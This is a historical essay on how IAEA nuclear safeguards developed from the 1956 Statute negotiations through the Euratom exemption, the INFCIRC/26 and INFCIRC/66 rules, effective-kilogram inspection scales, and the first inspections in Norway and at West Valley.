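Both complaints were accurate, but neither showed that looser rules would be safe. An exemption for natural uranium would have left the plutonium route to a bomb without inspection. If safeguards had stopped after the first generation of material, a country could have escaped them by running its fuel through a reactor once. Bechhoefer and Stein read India's amendment as exempting even the plutonium produced in an assisted reactor, though Goldschmidt recalled that India accepted safeguards on plutonium. India also had a practical interest,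 because it planned to use natural uranium in its CIRUS reactor and did not want inspectors there.

The Americans had no real answer to the charge of unfairness. Bechhoefer and Stein argued that the world was safer with three nuclear powers than with more than eighty. This is a good reason to stop weapons from spreading, but it gives inspected countries nothing in return for accepting rules that the three powers escaped.

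Bhabha's most interesting argument was that strict safeguards were an illusion, because any nuclear help could be military help. A country that received uranium for its power stations could put its own uranium into bombs, and it could move trained staff to weapons work. The agency might confirm that every gram it had supplied was still in peaceful use while its help sped up the same country's weapons programme. Bhabha proposed that the agency should help only countries with no military programme. Checking that a country had no such programme would have meant inspecting everything the country did, but India was asking for less inspection.

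India also wanted each country's safeguards to rest on its own agreement with the agency rather than on the Statute. Wadsworth had warned Dulles in April that this would weaken the agency's position in every negotiation, because a country could bargain over powers that the Statute would otherwise have fixed. India did secure a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement".

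France backed India on natural uranium. Goldschmidt argued that severe safeguards would deter countries from coming to the agency. This was a sensible worry, because the agency could inspect only countries that asked for its help. Fischer gives a less flattering reason, that the French resented American efforts to keep them from getting the bomb.

In October 1955 the Soviet Union had asked for a staff of inspectors, provided that they respected the "sovereign rights" of the countries they visited. But in New York its delegate, Georgy Zarubin, called the proposed inspections a violation of sovereignty. He said it would be enough for a country to promise not to make weapons and to report how it had used the agency's help. He argued that inspections would matter only as part of a general ban on nuclear weapons, and only if they covered the suppliers as well. He had a fair point about the suppliers,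 as India did, but his alternative would have left the agency to take each government's word.

A clause on surplus plutonium nearly broke up the conference. The US State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), the Washington text, required a country to deposit with the agency all the plutonium its reactors produced, except for amounts the agency authorised for a specified peaceful use. Bhabha objected that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" decide for ever how much fuel a country could have, perhaps for political or commercial reasons. The Americans replied that plutonium then had few peaceful uses, so India's plan would let stocks of potential bomb material pile up around the world. Even if inspectors counted those stocks, a government could expel the inspectors and keep the material.

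On 19 October, the day the conference was due to vote on the article, the Soviet Union backed India. Goldschmidt feared either deadlock or a narrow American victory. He and the Swiss observer, August Lindt, proposed letting each country keep the plutonium it judged it needed for research and for reactors it had or was building. The rest would still go to the agency. The Americans asked for 48 hours and took the proposal to Dulles and Strauss. During long talks on Sunday, the Canadians argued for acceptance and the British leaned against it. By evening the Americans, Canadians and British had all agreed, and India followed that night. According to Goldschmidt's *Les origines de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1977), the article passed the next day with one abstention.

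In return for the help, India stopped pushing its proposal to bar countries with military programmes. This suited France. Within weeks, after the Anglo-French invasion of Egypt failed, Prime Minister Guy Mollet decided to press ahead with a French bomb.

The Americans made only a limited concession. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards, and Bechhoefer and Stein noted that with the technology of 1956 a country could claim very little plutonium for its reactors, so most of it would still have to go to the agency. But a country could now claim the plutonium it needed, where before it would have needed the agency's permission to keep it. As countries built more reactors that could burn plutonium, they would be able to keep more of it.

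### When the powers applied

A country could avoid the agency's safeguards altogether. Under Article III.A.5, the agency would apply safeguards to its own assistance. It could also apply them to a supply agreement between other countries, but only if the parties asked. Wadsworth told Dulles that members did not have to supply fissile material, put their supply agreements under the agency or "accept any form of inspection", and that their only specific commitment was to pay a small share of the budget.

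Countries normally came under safeguards through an "agency project", defined in Article XI. A country would ask for help with a reactor, for example, and the Board would consider whether the plan was useful, safe and properly funded, and whether the country could manage without the agency. If the Board approved, the country would sign an agreement with the agency, promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepting the relevant safeguards from Article XII. The agency could not waive safeguards entirely, but Bechhoefer and Stein were unsure what would happen if an agreement listed weaker safeguards than the Statute's.

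A country with its own uranium, or with a friendly supplier, could therefore join the agency, sit on its Board and build reactors without ever being inspected. The drafters had expected members to turn to the agency for scarce uranium and the latest technology, and most countries would then have accepted inspection in return. But uranium was no longer scarce by the time the agency opened.

The light obligations also made agreement possible. In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bechhoefer (1959) considered the most significant feature of the negotiations to be that they succeeded, with the United States and the Soviet Union on the same side of an atomic treaty. But Wadsworth had advised Dulles to judge Soviet cooperation in light of how little the draft required of the major suppliers. If the Statute had required every member to accept inspectors, the Americans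 and the Soviets would have had to accept them too or openly exempt themselves, and it is hard to imagine them doing either in 1956.

A late addition to the Statute gave the agency a way to grow. Thailand proposed that a country should also be able to ask the agency to apply safeguards "to any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy", whether or not the agency had helped with them. Fischer thinks the Americans were obviously behind the idea. The more cynical delegates thought it naive, since no sensible government would volunteer for inspection. The conference accepted it anyway. In a late-night session, the committee tidying up the text left out a rule for recovering the cost of these inspections because they seemed so unlikely.

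The cynics were wrong. Governments did later ask for inspections of all their nuclear material, although they did so because the NPT required it. The Thai clause gave the agency the legal power to accept these requests. Without it, Fischer argues, the agency would have had to rely on the wording on supply agreements, which the drafters had meant for a different purpose. That wording would not have covered the later offers by nuclear powers to open some of their civilian plants.

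In 1956 the requests that mattered were those from suppliers and their customers. The United States already had many supply agreements, and it could have given the agency's inspectors work at once by moving inspections under those agreements to the agency. The twelve countries did not discuss this in their formal meetings. Wadsworth raised it privately with Zarubin, and in July the Soviet government replied that the matter could wait until governments had ratified the Statute. The agency could not prove that its safeguards were adequate and its management efficient without something to inspect, but Wadsworth told Dulles that the United States could not settle its position until the agency had proved both.

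## Why did states go around the agency at first, and how did inspections come back to it?

The United States began sharing nuclear technology before the agency existed. In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which drastically amended the McMahon Act and opened the way to nuclear supply agreements with individual countries. Under these bilateral agreements, the United States supplied reactors and fuel, and the customer promised to use them peacefully and to admit American inspectors. Turkey concluded the first in May 1955, more than two years before the agency's Statute came into force. By the end of 1959, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, 42 countries had one. The Soviet Union started more slowly but had 26 partners by 1968.

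The United States and the Soviet Union were competing for friends, especially in developing countries. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union was first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". Soviet customers did not have to accept inspectors of any kind. They promised peaceful use and agreed to send their used fuel back to the Soviet Union. This was a precaution because the used fuel contained plutonium, but other governments could not check that all the fuel had been returned.

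### Why suppliers and buyers dealt directly

Many members of Congress liked bilateral agreements because these let them control who received American uranium. The agency would have had to consider requests from any member, including the Soviet Union's allies. It also had no working safeguards, while the American agreements at least provided for some.

Buyers had little reason to object, because dealing directly with the supplier was simpler and quicker than going through Vienna and cost no more. In a progress report circulated in mid-1958 (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*), the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that the agency would have trouble competing unless it could get nuclear material on better terms than its members could get for themselves. American law made this very difficult, because the government could supply the agency only on terms comparable to those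 it gave domestic customers. Direct customers could also get a $350,000 grant towards a research reactor, and the United States committed eight of these grants in the six months the report covered.

Most of the American agreements anticipated that the agency would eventually take over inspections, but in the meantime the Americans did not inspect very much. By mid-1958, their teams had checked the start-up and early operation of the six American-built reactors then in use abroad, and had met no difficulties. Two years later the State Department admitted in its *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State* that American safeguards had "very little validity in fact", because the United States was unable or unwilling to police them properly. The department was defending a decision to let Europeans inspect themselves, so it had a motive to play down the American alternative. Still, the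 admission was damaging, because most of the agency's potential customers were using the American system.

### A supplier without customers

As soon as it could, the agency asked the known producers what nuclear material they would make available. Canada, India, Portugal, South Africa, Norway and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) offered material, in addition to the American, Soviet and British pledges. Apart from tiny amounts, none of it ever went to Vienna. The agency never built a store or hired guards, and since it had nothing to charge for, it never drew up the scale of charges that the Statute required.

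The bilateral agreements covered much larger amounts. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Japan have up to 2,700 kg of uranium-235 over ten years, more than half of what it had pledged to the agency for the whole world. That year it also planned to sell Euratom 30,000 kg over twenty years, six times the pledge. In May the Atomic Energy Commission allowed American uranium producers to sell privately abroad, under licence. A country could buy up to 1,000 kg of natural uranium this way without a safeguards agreement.

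The agency found little work even as a broker. Nuclear power was growing more slowly than expected, and a government that wanted a reactor could ask the supplier directly. Some years later, Mexico and Yugoslavia did ask the agency to arrange the supply of American power reactors. Fischer thinks they probably preferred, for political reasons, not to be seen buying from a superpower, and he calls the arrangement a legal fiction.

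The agency's safeguards were supposed to come with its help, so when it failed as a supplier, it also failed as an inspectorate. Cole, the first Director General, saw the danger and pressed Washington to change its policy, but he had very little to bargain with.

### Eighty-four meetings

Sterling Cole arrived in Vienna in December 1957. He had chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the powerful body through which Congress oversaw the American nuclear programme. The Americans had insisted, over Soviet objections, that an American lead the agency, and they hoped that Cole's standing in Congress would protect it during its first years.

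Cole was not a natural diplomat. He spoke only English, had little administrative experience and was impatient with protocol. European officials resented his ignorance of nuclear science, his expensive projects and his salary, which was second only to the UN Secretary-General's. Paul Jolles, who had run the preparations for the agency, still controlled nearly all the staff when Cole arrived, and the two men did not get on. The agency had made hardly any progress by June 1958, when the Board began to demand a written progress report from Cole every two months. Some members wanted to draft special regulations for the Director General's conduct, but the majority decided that the Statute did not require them.

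The Board met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958, more than twice a week. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, remarked that the Cold War raged more violently there than in the UN. Although the General Conference had already approved a Division of Safeguards, the Board spent 25 meetings on whether to recruit the division's first staff. It also quarrelled over much smaller matters. In 1959 the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which some Western governments considered a front for the far left, applied for the right to attend certain meetings. Western members objected, and it was said that the federation had accused the Americans of dropping poisoned flies on North Korea. After the majority rejected the application, the Soviet Union and its allies blocked every other organisation's. The Board argued for nearly two years and then quietly gave up granting that right to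 anyone.

On 27 June 1958, the Western majority that Wadsworth had predicted in 1956 defeated, by 17 votes to 6, an Indian proposal to postpone creating the Division of Safeguards. The following month Cole appointed a Canadian physicist, Roger Smith, to run the division, but Smith still had nothing to inspect. *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of a recent history of the agency, notes that the agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and made no safeguards inspection until 1962.

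Cole ended up with few allies. The Soviet government distrusted him because he was American, and the American government kept signing the agreements he complained about, including the one over which he suffered his worst defeat.

### The Euratom agreement

Euratom, the atomic energy community of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, came into being on 1 January 1958. Western Europe was the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union that was planning nuclear power on a large scale. The Suez crisis of 1956 had shown how much Western Europe depended on imported oil, and Euratom wanted American help to build nuclear power stations totalling 1,000 megawatts by 1963. The stations would cost up to $350 million, of which the United States would lend $135 million. The United States would also sell Euratom the fuel, guarantee a ceiling on the cost of making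 the fuel elements, and pay half the cost of a joint research programme.

Other customers let Americans inspect, but Euratom refused to let either the Americans or the IAEA inspect the stations. Its own inspectors would check that its members did not divert the material, and the IAEA would have no right to inspect. The Americans would help to set up the system, could verify that it worked, and could end the programme if Euratom did not keep to the agreed principles.

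Cole protested to Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission on 12 May 1958. He then wrote to Eisenhower, in a letter dated 15 May by the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960*. He argued that if Europe could inspect itself, other regions would demand the same right, and there would soon be a "Latinatom" in Latin America. Robert McKinney, the American member of the Board, told the State Department in a telegram that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

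On 23 May, Secretary of State Dulles told Strauss in a covering letter that Cole's protest had not changed his views. He explained them in a second letter sent that day, printed as *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles*. Two months of talks had convinced him that Euratom would break off negotiations if the Americans insisted on inspecting. He thought the new community needed equal status, so it could not accept outside inspectors until the major powers did. In his view, opening its plants to the IAEA was a "political impossibility" because the inspectors might include Soviet and East European citizens. He also wanted Congress to act before it adjourned for the summer.

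The Europeans' argument about equality was much like India's in 1956. The Americans had resisted it then, but they accepted it from six allies whose unity they wanted to encourage. The worry about Soviet inspectors was easier to answer, because the Statute already required the agency to consult a country about its inspectors, and the rules the Board approved in 1961 let a government refuse any of them. A ban on Soviet inspectors might have eased the Europeans' stated fear, but it would not have given them the equal status that Dulles thought essential.

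Fischer also attributes the decision to the fact that Euratom was already applying a comprehensive safeguards system while the IAEA had none. This seems to conflict with the American documents. Dulles wrote that the agreement would encourage Euratom to develop such a system, and the progress report of that summer promised American help to set it up. Euratom had inspectors at work by 1960, but in May 1958 it was less than five months old. The Americans were choosing between two inspectorates that existed mainly on paper, and their choice helped decide which would be ready first.

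The two sides met in Washington on 6 June. Strauss supported Cole, arguing that Euratom should not be allowed to inspect itself and that other regions might form their own atomic organisations to escape international inspection. The dispute reached the newspapers that weekend, and on 9 June Bernard Baruch wrote to Eisenhower seeking reassurance that Euratom would not inspect itself. By then it was very late to change the text. Signing had begun in Brussels on 29 May and finished in Washington on 18 June, according to the Department of State Bulletin's *Agreement between the US Administration and the European Atomic Energy Community* (1958). Eisenhower asked Congress to approve the agreement on 23 June in his *Message from the President to the Congress* (1958). A fuller agreement for cooperation followed on 8 November and came into force in February 1959.

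Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about European unity than about the agency. They hoped that shared institutions would bind a peaceful and democratic West Germany to its neighbours and end its old enmity with France. American firms also stood to profit, because the stations would use American reactors. In April the president of Westinghouse had told Eisenhower that the firm needed a subsidy to compete in Europe with British firms, which he claimed their government was subsidising.

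Cole did win some concessions. The IAEA would have the first option to buy any plutonium that Euratom did not need for peaceful purposes, but this was of little use to an agency with a budget of $4 million and nowhere to keep plutonium. Euratom also promised to consult the agency so that their systems were "reasonably compatible", and to discuss with the Americans whether the agency might take over some of the work. These promises probably achieved little. Euratom made a similar agreement with Canada in 1959, and three years later a Euratom official conceded that the agreement's provisions on the IAEA had never had any real effect.

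The power programme that had seemed urgent also disappointed. Oil was no longer scarce, and when the partners invited proposals for reactors, they received only one firm offer, for a station in Italy. By January 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission had decided to end the first phase with that single project. The State Department kept defending Euratom as part of European integration, which had always been its main reason for supporting it. But as energy policy, the agreement gained the Americans very little, and it kept the IAEA out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s.

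### What the exemption cost the agency

A confidential Australian assessment, which reached the State Department in the summer of 1958, predicted much of the damage. The Australians thought Eastern Europe might make similar arrangements, which would leave the countries most likely to develop nuclear power outside the agency's control. Safeguards would then apply only to the "have-not countries", as India had always said they would, and Moscow could accuse the Americans of insincerity. Other UN bodies were already starting their own programmes on radioactive isotopes in farming and medicine. The Australians thought the agency's special status might be hard to justify if it was left with only the atomic work that no other body had taken on.

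Fischer considers the effect on the Soviet Union the most serious. Moscow distrusted West Germany more than any other country, and IAEA inspectors would have given it some view of the German nuclear industry. Once the Americans had excluded the inspectors, the Soviet Union had no incentive to help build up the agency's safeguards, and it sided with India and the other critics.

This explanation is plausible, but it probably accounts for why the Soviet Union stayed hostile rather than why it became hostile. Its delegate attacked inspections as a violation of sovereignty in New York in 1956, before the Euratom agreement existed. When the Soviet Union began to support IAEA safeguards in 1963, Euratom was still exempt. Access to West Germany would have given Moscow a good reason to change its mind sooner, but it evidently changed its mind without that access.

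### Japan asks for inspectors

Japan gave the agency its first real chance to apply safeguards when it requested natural uranium for its JRR-3 research reactor through the agency instead of buying it directly. Canada in effect donated the fuel. The two governments wanted to put the Statute's safeguards into practice and break the deadlock on the Board. After several days of argument in January 1959, the Board approved a set of safeguards for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. Nobody wanted to repeat the argument for every shipment, so the staff began to draft general rules.

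In September 1958 Japan had also proposed that the agency take over safeguards on everything Japan received under its bilateral agreement with the United States. The Americans agreed, but only "when the Agency is prepared to undertake this service". This condition raised the problem Wadsworth had left unsolved in 1956, that the agency could hardly prepare without inspections to do.

Bringing inspections back to the agency took five years. In January 1961 the Board approved the agency's first general safeguards rules, INFCIRC/26, which covered only smaller reactors but gave suppliers a common standard for the first time. Later that year the United States, Canada and Japan proposed talks on replacing bilateral safeguards with the agency's. In 1962 the United States invited the agency's inspectors to practise on four American reactors, including one power reactor.

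### Persuasion with some leverage

Every bilateral partner except Japan objected strenuously when the Americans proposed switching to IAEA inspectors, though Bechhoefer and Stein had thought some might prefer them. The partners were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, and the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country.

From 1961 to 1963, officials in the Kennedy administration debated whether to persuade these countries or use more coercive means. *IAEA Safeguards* (Erlewine, 1962), sent to Washington, records a meeting in Brussels on 10 October 1962 at which American officials described a fairly coercive plan to Euratom. Any country that wanted American nuclear material or equipment would have to accept IAEA safeguards on whatever the existing rules could cover. If the Board later extended the rules to larger plants, the customer would have to discuss extending the inspections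 too, and either side could end the agreement if they could not agree. Customers could still buy directly from the United States, though they would have to consider buying through the agency first. Because direct purchases would also carry IAEA safeguards, inspection would no longer depend on the agency's success as a supplier.

The plan would not apply to Euratom, its members or certain other countries, such as Britain. The Americans asked Euratom, the one organisation that had refused the IAEA's inspectors, how best to get everyone else to accept them. They argued that international inspections would reassure the whole world, whereas American inspections reassured only the United States. They also thought the experience might be useful if governments ever agreed to disarm. Van Helmont, a Euratom official, doubted this because inspectors trained on research reactors would not be much help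 in checking the large and varied plants that mattered for arms control. His objection was sensible at the time, and the best answer to it was to have the inspectors work on larger plants.

The Americans listed the likely complaints. Some governments thought the IAEA was too political, its Board too slow, or its staff not competent enough. Others feared for their commercial secrets. The most serious risk was that a country would cancel a worthwhile project or find a supplier who required less of it.

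Western suppliers had been trying for years to prevent this by agreeing on common terms, but they could not agree on how intrusive inspections should be. In 1957 France had offered to accept Canadian controls on natural uranium if Canada would charge less than the price of uranium sold without them. Canada refused, but the offer shows that a buyer could treat inspection as a reason to ask for a lower price. At the Brussels meeting another Euratom official, Foch, doubted that all suppliers would agree to insist on IAEA safeguards. He also mentioned an awkward consequence if they did. France might soon export some thorium to the United States and could then, in theory, require the Americans to accept IAEA inspectors.

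The administration settled on persuasion as a general rule because so many countries had misgivings, but it had a very strong bargaining position. Foch called the United States the only substantial supplier, and many of its bilateral agreements were coming up for amendment. A government whose programme depended on American reactors and enriched fuel could complain about the new inspectors, but it could not easily let its agreement lapse. Washington decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended agreements except those with Euratom, and Britain followed. Fischer writes that the partners accepted this, "however reluctantly".

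The agreement Japan had asked for came first, on 23 September 1963. The United States, Japan and the IAEA agreed to put all nuclear plants and fuel of American origin in Japan under the agency's safeguards. These included two large reactors, one of them a demonstration power reactor, and eleven smaller reactors and experimental assemblies. That month Britain and Japan also told the agency that they would do the same for British supplies, including the Tokai-1 power station, which was due to start up in 1965.

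By the middle of 1964 the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had agreements with 32 states, covering 82 plants, and its safeguards budget had more than tripled since 1965. It mainly inspected what other suppliers had sold, under the clause of the Statute that let the parties to a supply agreement ask it to apply safeguards. American officials at first saw IAEA safeguards as a stopgap until governments agreed to disarm. They did not foresee that transferring their inspections to the agency would prepare it to inspect whole national programmes under the NPT.

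## What could inspectors do under the first safeguards rules, 1961 to 1968?

When the Board refused in June 1958 to put off creating a safeguards division, the agency had no rules for inspectors to follow. It wrote its first set for a single reactor, Japan's JRR-3. Under the strict agreements of March 1959, printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* (1959), Japan promised not to use the roughly three tonnes of natural uranium, or any plutonium made from it, for any military purpose. Japan also accepted whatever detailed safeguards the Board might set after consulting Japan, and agreed that the Board could make it comply with a decision while it was disputing that decision.

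These terms lasted less than three years. A second IAEA notice, *The Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium* (1962), records that the Board cancelled JRR-3's safeguards against diversion on 28 February 1962. Japan's promise remained in force, but the agency would no longer check it. The Board had by then approved general rules that exempted countries with no more than 10 tonnes of declared natural uranium, and Japan was under the limit.

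The exemption was generous. By a common rule of thumb, a reactor burning natural uranium makes a little under a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. JRR-3 was designed for 10 megawatts, so it could make between 2 and 3 kg in a year of steady running. The IAEA later took 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, and JRR-3 could have made that much in three or four years. Japan had asked for inspectors and was unlikely to cheat, but any other government could claim the same exemption.

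### INFCIRC/26

The Board took about twenty months to agree on the general rules, INFCIRC/26. The staff produced the first drafts in May 1959. Early in 1960 the Board gave them to a committee under Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute, to combine and simplify. The committee included members from India and the Soviet Union, the leading opponents of safeguards. That autumn the General Conference supported the text by 43 votes to 19, and the Board approved it on 31 January 1961. The quarrels had affected the wording, and *History of the IAEA* quotes a description of it as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history".

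The first rules, published as the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), allowed the agency to safeguard reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat, the nuclear material they used and produced, and small research laboratories. The rules covered most research reactors and a few small power stations, but not the large stations that suppliers were beginning to sell, such as Tokai-1 in Japan, which would produce 585 megawatts of heat.

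Safeguards applied when the agency supplied nuclear material or a reactor, when it gave substantial help with a reactor, or when governments asked for them. But a country could receive material from the agency without inspection as long as its total declared peaceful stock stayed small. Besides the 10 tonnes of natural uranium, it could have 20 tonnes of thorium and 200 grams of plutonium or fully enriched uranium. Between 200 grams and a kilogram, safeguards were "nominal", meaning that the government sent one report a year and had no routine inspections. Reactors of less than 3 megawatts were exempt, up to a total of 6 megawatts in any country. Mines and ore-processing plants were always exempt.

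The draft that went to the General Conference had a lower limit for natural uranium. According to the IAEA's (1960) summary, safeguards would have begun at 2 tonnes and stayed nominal up to 10. Japan would still have had to report on JRR-3 once a year, and the agency could have sent inspectors if something unusual happened. India had failed in 1956 to get all natural uranium exempted, but the final rules exempted enough to supply a small reactor.

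The rules distinguished between "attaching" safeguards and "applying" them. The agency attached safeguards to things it had a lasting right to follow, such as a reactor it had supplied. It applied them to those things and also to any plant that was temporarily holding them. If the agency supplied a reactor, any fuel the country put through it came under safeguards, even the country's own uranium, and so did the plutonium that formed inside. If the agency supplied only fuel, and the country burned it in a reactor of its own, inspectors could enter that reactor only while the fuel was there. They would then follow the fuel and its plutonium to the next place.

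In INFCIRC/26, the Board's 1961 rules, safeguards also covered only one generation of new material. They applied to plutonium made in supplied fuel, but not to any further material that a country made by burning that plutonium in another reactor. This was narrower than what Bhabha had complained about in 1956, when he said safeguards would follow India's material for ever.

Once a reactor was under safeguards, the agency used the methods in the Statute: design approval, records, reports and inspections. The government normally reported to the agency twice a year. It had 48 hours to report an accident or an unusual loss, and it had to give two weeks' notice before moving material in a way that changed the quantity under safeguards. Inspectors checked the reports against the records, measured and sampled the material, and tested the operator's instruments.

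Inspectors were to visit a reactor often enough that the likely error in measuring its material between visits stayed within 200 grams of plutonium or its equivalent. The rules defined this error as one standard deviation, so if errors follow the usual bell curve, about one in three would be larger. Even an error several times the 200-gram limit would be well below the amount needed for a bomb. The rules also capped routine inspections. For example, a 2-megawatt research reactor burning 90 per cent enriched fuel could have at most one a year, and a 100-megawatt power reactor burning natural uranium at most six.

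### The Inspectors' Document

In June 1961 the Board put separate rules on inspectors into effect, usually called the Inspectors' Document and printed in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961). Before sending an inspector, the Director General had to give the government the person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The government had 30 days to accept or refuse, and could withdraw its acceptance at any time. If it refused, the Director General would propose someone else. If repeated refusals held up inspections, he could take the matter to the Board.

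The Statute had required the agency only to consult the government, so this was a loss of power. In practice the agency gave up a little more. Fischer recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that the Board also wanted the Director General to sound out each government informally before proposing an inspector. This would avoid the embarrassment of a formal refusal that might look like prejudice, for instance if apartheid South Africa turned down a black inspector or Israel an Arab one.

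For a routine inspection, the agency had to give the government at least a week's notice, with the inspectors' names, the time and place of their arrival and departure, and the plants and material they would inspect. It could cut this to 24 hours for a special inspection after an unusual incident. The government chose where the inspectors entered and left the country, which routes they took and how they travelled. Its officials could accompany the inspectors as long as this caused no delay. Afterwards the agency told the government what the inspectors had found, and if the government disagreed, it could send its own report to the Board.

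Fischer writes that many governments were shocked at the thought of foreigners inspecting their most advanced laboratories and plants. They feared industrial and military spying. They also resented that the nuclear powers, the Euratom countries and the Soviet Union's allies would not have to accept these inspections.

An audit can still detect missing fuel when the operator has a week's notice. An operator who has lost or diverted fuel cannot easily replace it in a week, or invent months of operating records that match the amount left. But if the country also has uninspected material of the same kind, it can borrow some to fill the gap during the inspection, because the inspectors would have no right to count the stock it came from.

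These rules bound a country only once the agency had written them into an agreement with it, as with INFCIRC/26, and both documents served mainly as a starting point for negotiation. They were useful even to suppliers that did their own inspecting. Downing (1968) explains in *International Inspections in the U. S* that the United States also used INFCIRC/26 as the standard for its bilateral safeguards.

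### Larger reactors and fuel plants

In February 1963 the Board agreed, without a dissenting vote, that the rules should cover reactors of any size. India had attacked the original rules, INFCIRC/26, but did not object to extending them. Fischer suggests this was because the extension would let the agency safeguard the power reactors that Canada and the United States were selling to India. The Soviet Union, which was coming to support safeguards, voted for the extension that June, and the Board gave its final approval in February 1964.

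For large reactors, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) raised the maximum to twelve routine inspections a year. If a reactor handled enough material to warrant more than twelve under the agency's scale, inspectors could enter at any time. The agency could also ask for reports during construction. The rules now covered every generation of material derived from a large reactor's plutonium, which restored the endless chain of safeguards that Bhabha had objected to.

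Randers then led a second group, which rewrote the whole system in about a year. The Board approved the new rules on 28 September 1965 and published them as INFCIRC/66, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965)* (1965). They were far easier to follow, and nobody voted against them at any stage. They also reduced the agency's power over reactor designs. INFCIRC/26 and the Statute had let the agency approve or reject a design. Under INFCIRC/66 it reviewed the design only to see whether safeguards would work there, and only the Board could ask a country to stop building or running a plant. But where inspectors had access at all times, they could now come without the week's notice if effective safeguards required it. The country and the agency had to settle the details of such visits in their agreement.

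The Board extended INFCIRC/66 to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. The complete text is the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968). Reactor fuel comes in solid elements that an inspector can count, but these plants handle material as liquid, powder or loose pieces, which an operator can divert a little at a time. The rules for them were therefore tighter than those for reactors. Both had to report every month, and inspectors could enter at any time once a plant handled more than a fairly small amount of material. At the largest reprocessing plants, inspectors would normally be there continuously. At fuel factories, the government had to warn the agency before mixing safeguarded material with other material, so that inspectors could watch.

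The Board wrote no procedures for enrichment plants because only the nuclear powers had any then. This was a reasonable choice of priorities, but it left inspectors with procedures for only one of the two routes to a bomb.

### Counting in effective kilograms

To decide how often to inspect a plant, the agency needed a way to compare very different materials. A kilogram of plutonium is far more dangerous than a kilogram of reactor fuel, which in turn is more dangerous than a kilogram of natural uranium. INFCIRC/66 converted them all into a common unit, the "effective kilogram":

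| Material | Effective kilograms | Amount that makes one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Weight in kg | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more | Weight in kg × enrichment² | 1.2 kg at 90 per cent; 25 kg at 20 per cent; 625 kg at 4 per cent |
| Uranium between 0.5 and 1 per cent, including natural uranium | Weight in kg × 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Uranium at 0.5 per cent or less, and thorium | Weight in kg × 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

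The formula squares the enrichment, written as a fraction (0.04 for 4 per cent), so uranium-235 counts for much less when it is diluted. The 625 kg of 4 per cent fuel in the table contain 25 kg of uranium-235, about enough for a bomb if it were highly enriched, yet they count as one effective kilogram. This made sense for a country that could not enrich uranium, but it badly understated the danger in a country with an enrichment plant, because most of the work of turning natural uranium into bomb material is done by the time it reaches 4 per cent.

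For each reactor, the agency worked out three quantities in effective kilograms: the material on site, the material passing through in a year, and the most fissile material the reactor could produce in a year. It then took the largest and looked up the maximum number of routine inspections:

| Effective kilograms | Maximum routine inspections a year |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 |
| More than 1, up to 5 | 1 |
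| More than 5, up to 10 | 2 |
| Each further 5, up to 60 | 1 more, reaching 12 |
| More than 60 | Access at all times |

One example is the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, which the United States had volunteered for inspection. According to the IAEA's *More Experience in Safeguards*, it produced 600 megawatts of heat from low-enriched uranium and made about 100 kg of plutonium a year. If its core held 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, the uranium on site would count as 20,000 × 0.04 × 0.04, or 32 effective kilograms, which would allow seven inspections a year. If the operator replaced a third of the core each year, the uranium passing through would count as about 11 effective kilograms, which would allow only three. But plutonium counted in full, so a year's production came to 100 effective kilograms. This was the largest of the three figures and well above 60, so inspectors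 could visit at any time.

At most large power stations burning low-enriched fuel, the plutonium figure would determine how often inspectors could visit, and nearly all of these stations would be open to them at any time. Under the same table, inspectors might be allowed to visit a small research reactor once a year or not at all. These were upper limits, and the agency had to keep inspections to the minimum it needed.

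### The first inspections

The agency made its first safeguards inspection in Norway in 1962, when it checked the design of a "zero-power" research reactor. This was probably NORA, since the IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Relating to a Project* (1961) sets out a joint research programme with a Norwegian reactor of that kind. A zero-power reactor runs at just enough power for physicists to study the chain reaction and makes almost no plutonium, so there was very little to divert. That year the agency also agreed to safeguard research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo, and began its practice inspections of the four American reactors.

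A much harder test came in 1967 at West Valley, New York, where a private company, Nuclear Fuel Services, ran a reprocessing plant. The plant was due to reprocess about ten tons of used fuel from Yankee. Much of the work took place by remote control behind concrete walls five feet thick, so inspectors had to rely on measurements, samples and calculations because they could not look at the material and count it.

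Sharpe (1968), in *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N. Y*, reports that the inspectors at West Valley wanted their own figures for the material that entered the plant, came out as product and went into the waste. They also watched to check that all the fuel entered the process and that plutonium left only by the official exits. Inspectors stayed at the plant from 27 July to 23 September, and the company began processing the fuel on 8 August. The agency's inspectors had never before inspected a reprocessing plant or lived beside a plant they were inspecting.

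At the end, less than 0.3 per cent of the material was unaccounted for, a very good result for a first attempt. On 100 kg of plutonium, Yankee's output for a year, that would be less than 300 grams. But at a plant that separated 5,000 kg a year, 0.3 per cent would be 15 kg, nearly two bombs' worth, and inspectors would have trouble telling whether somebody had taken it or the instruments were slightly off.
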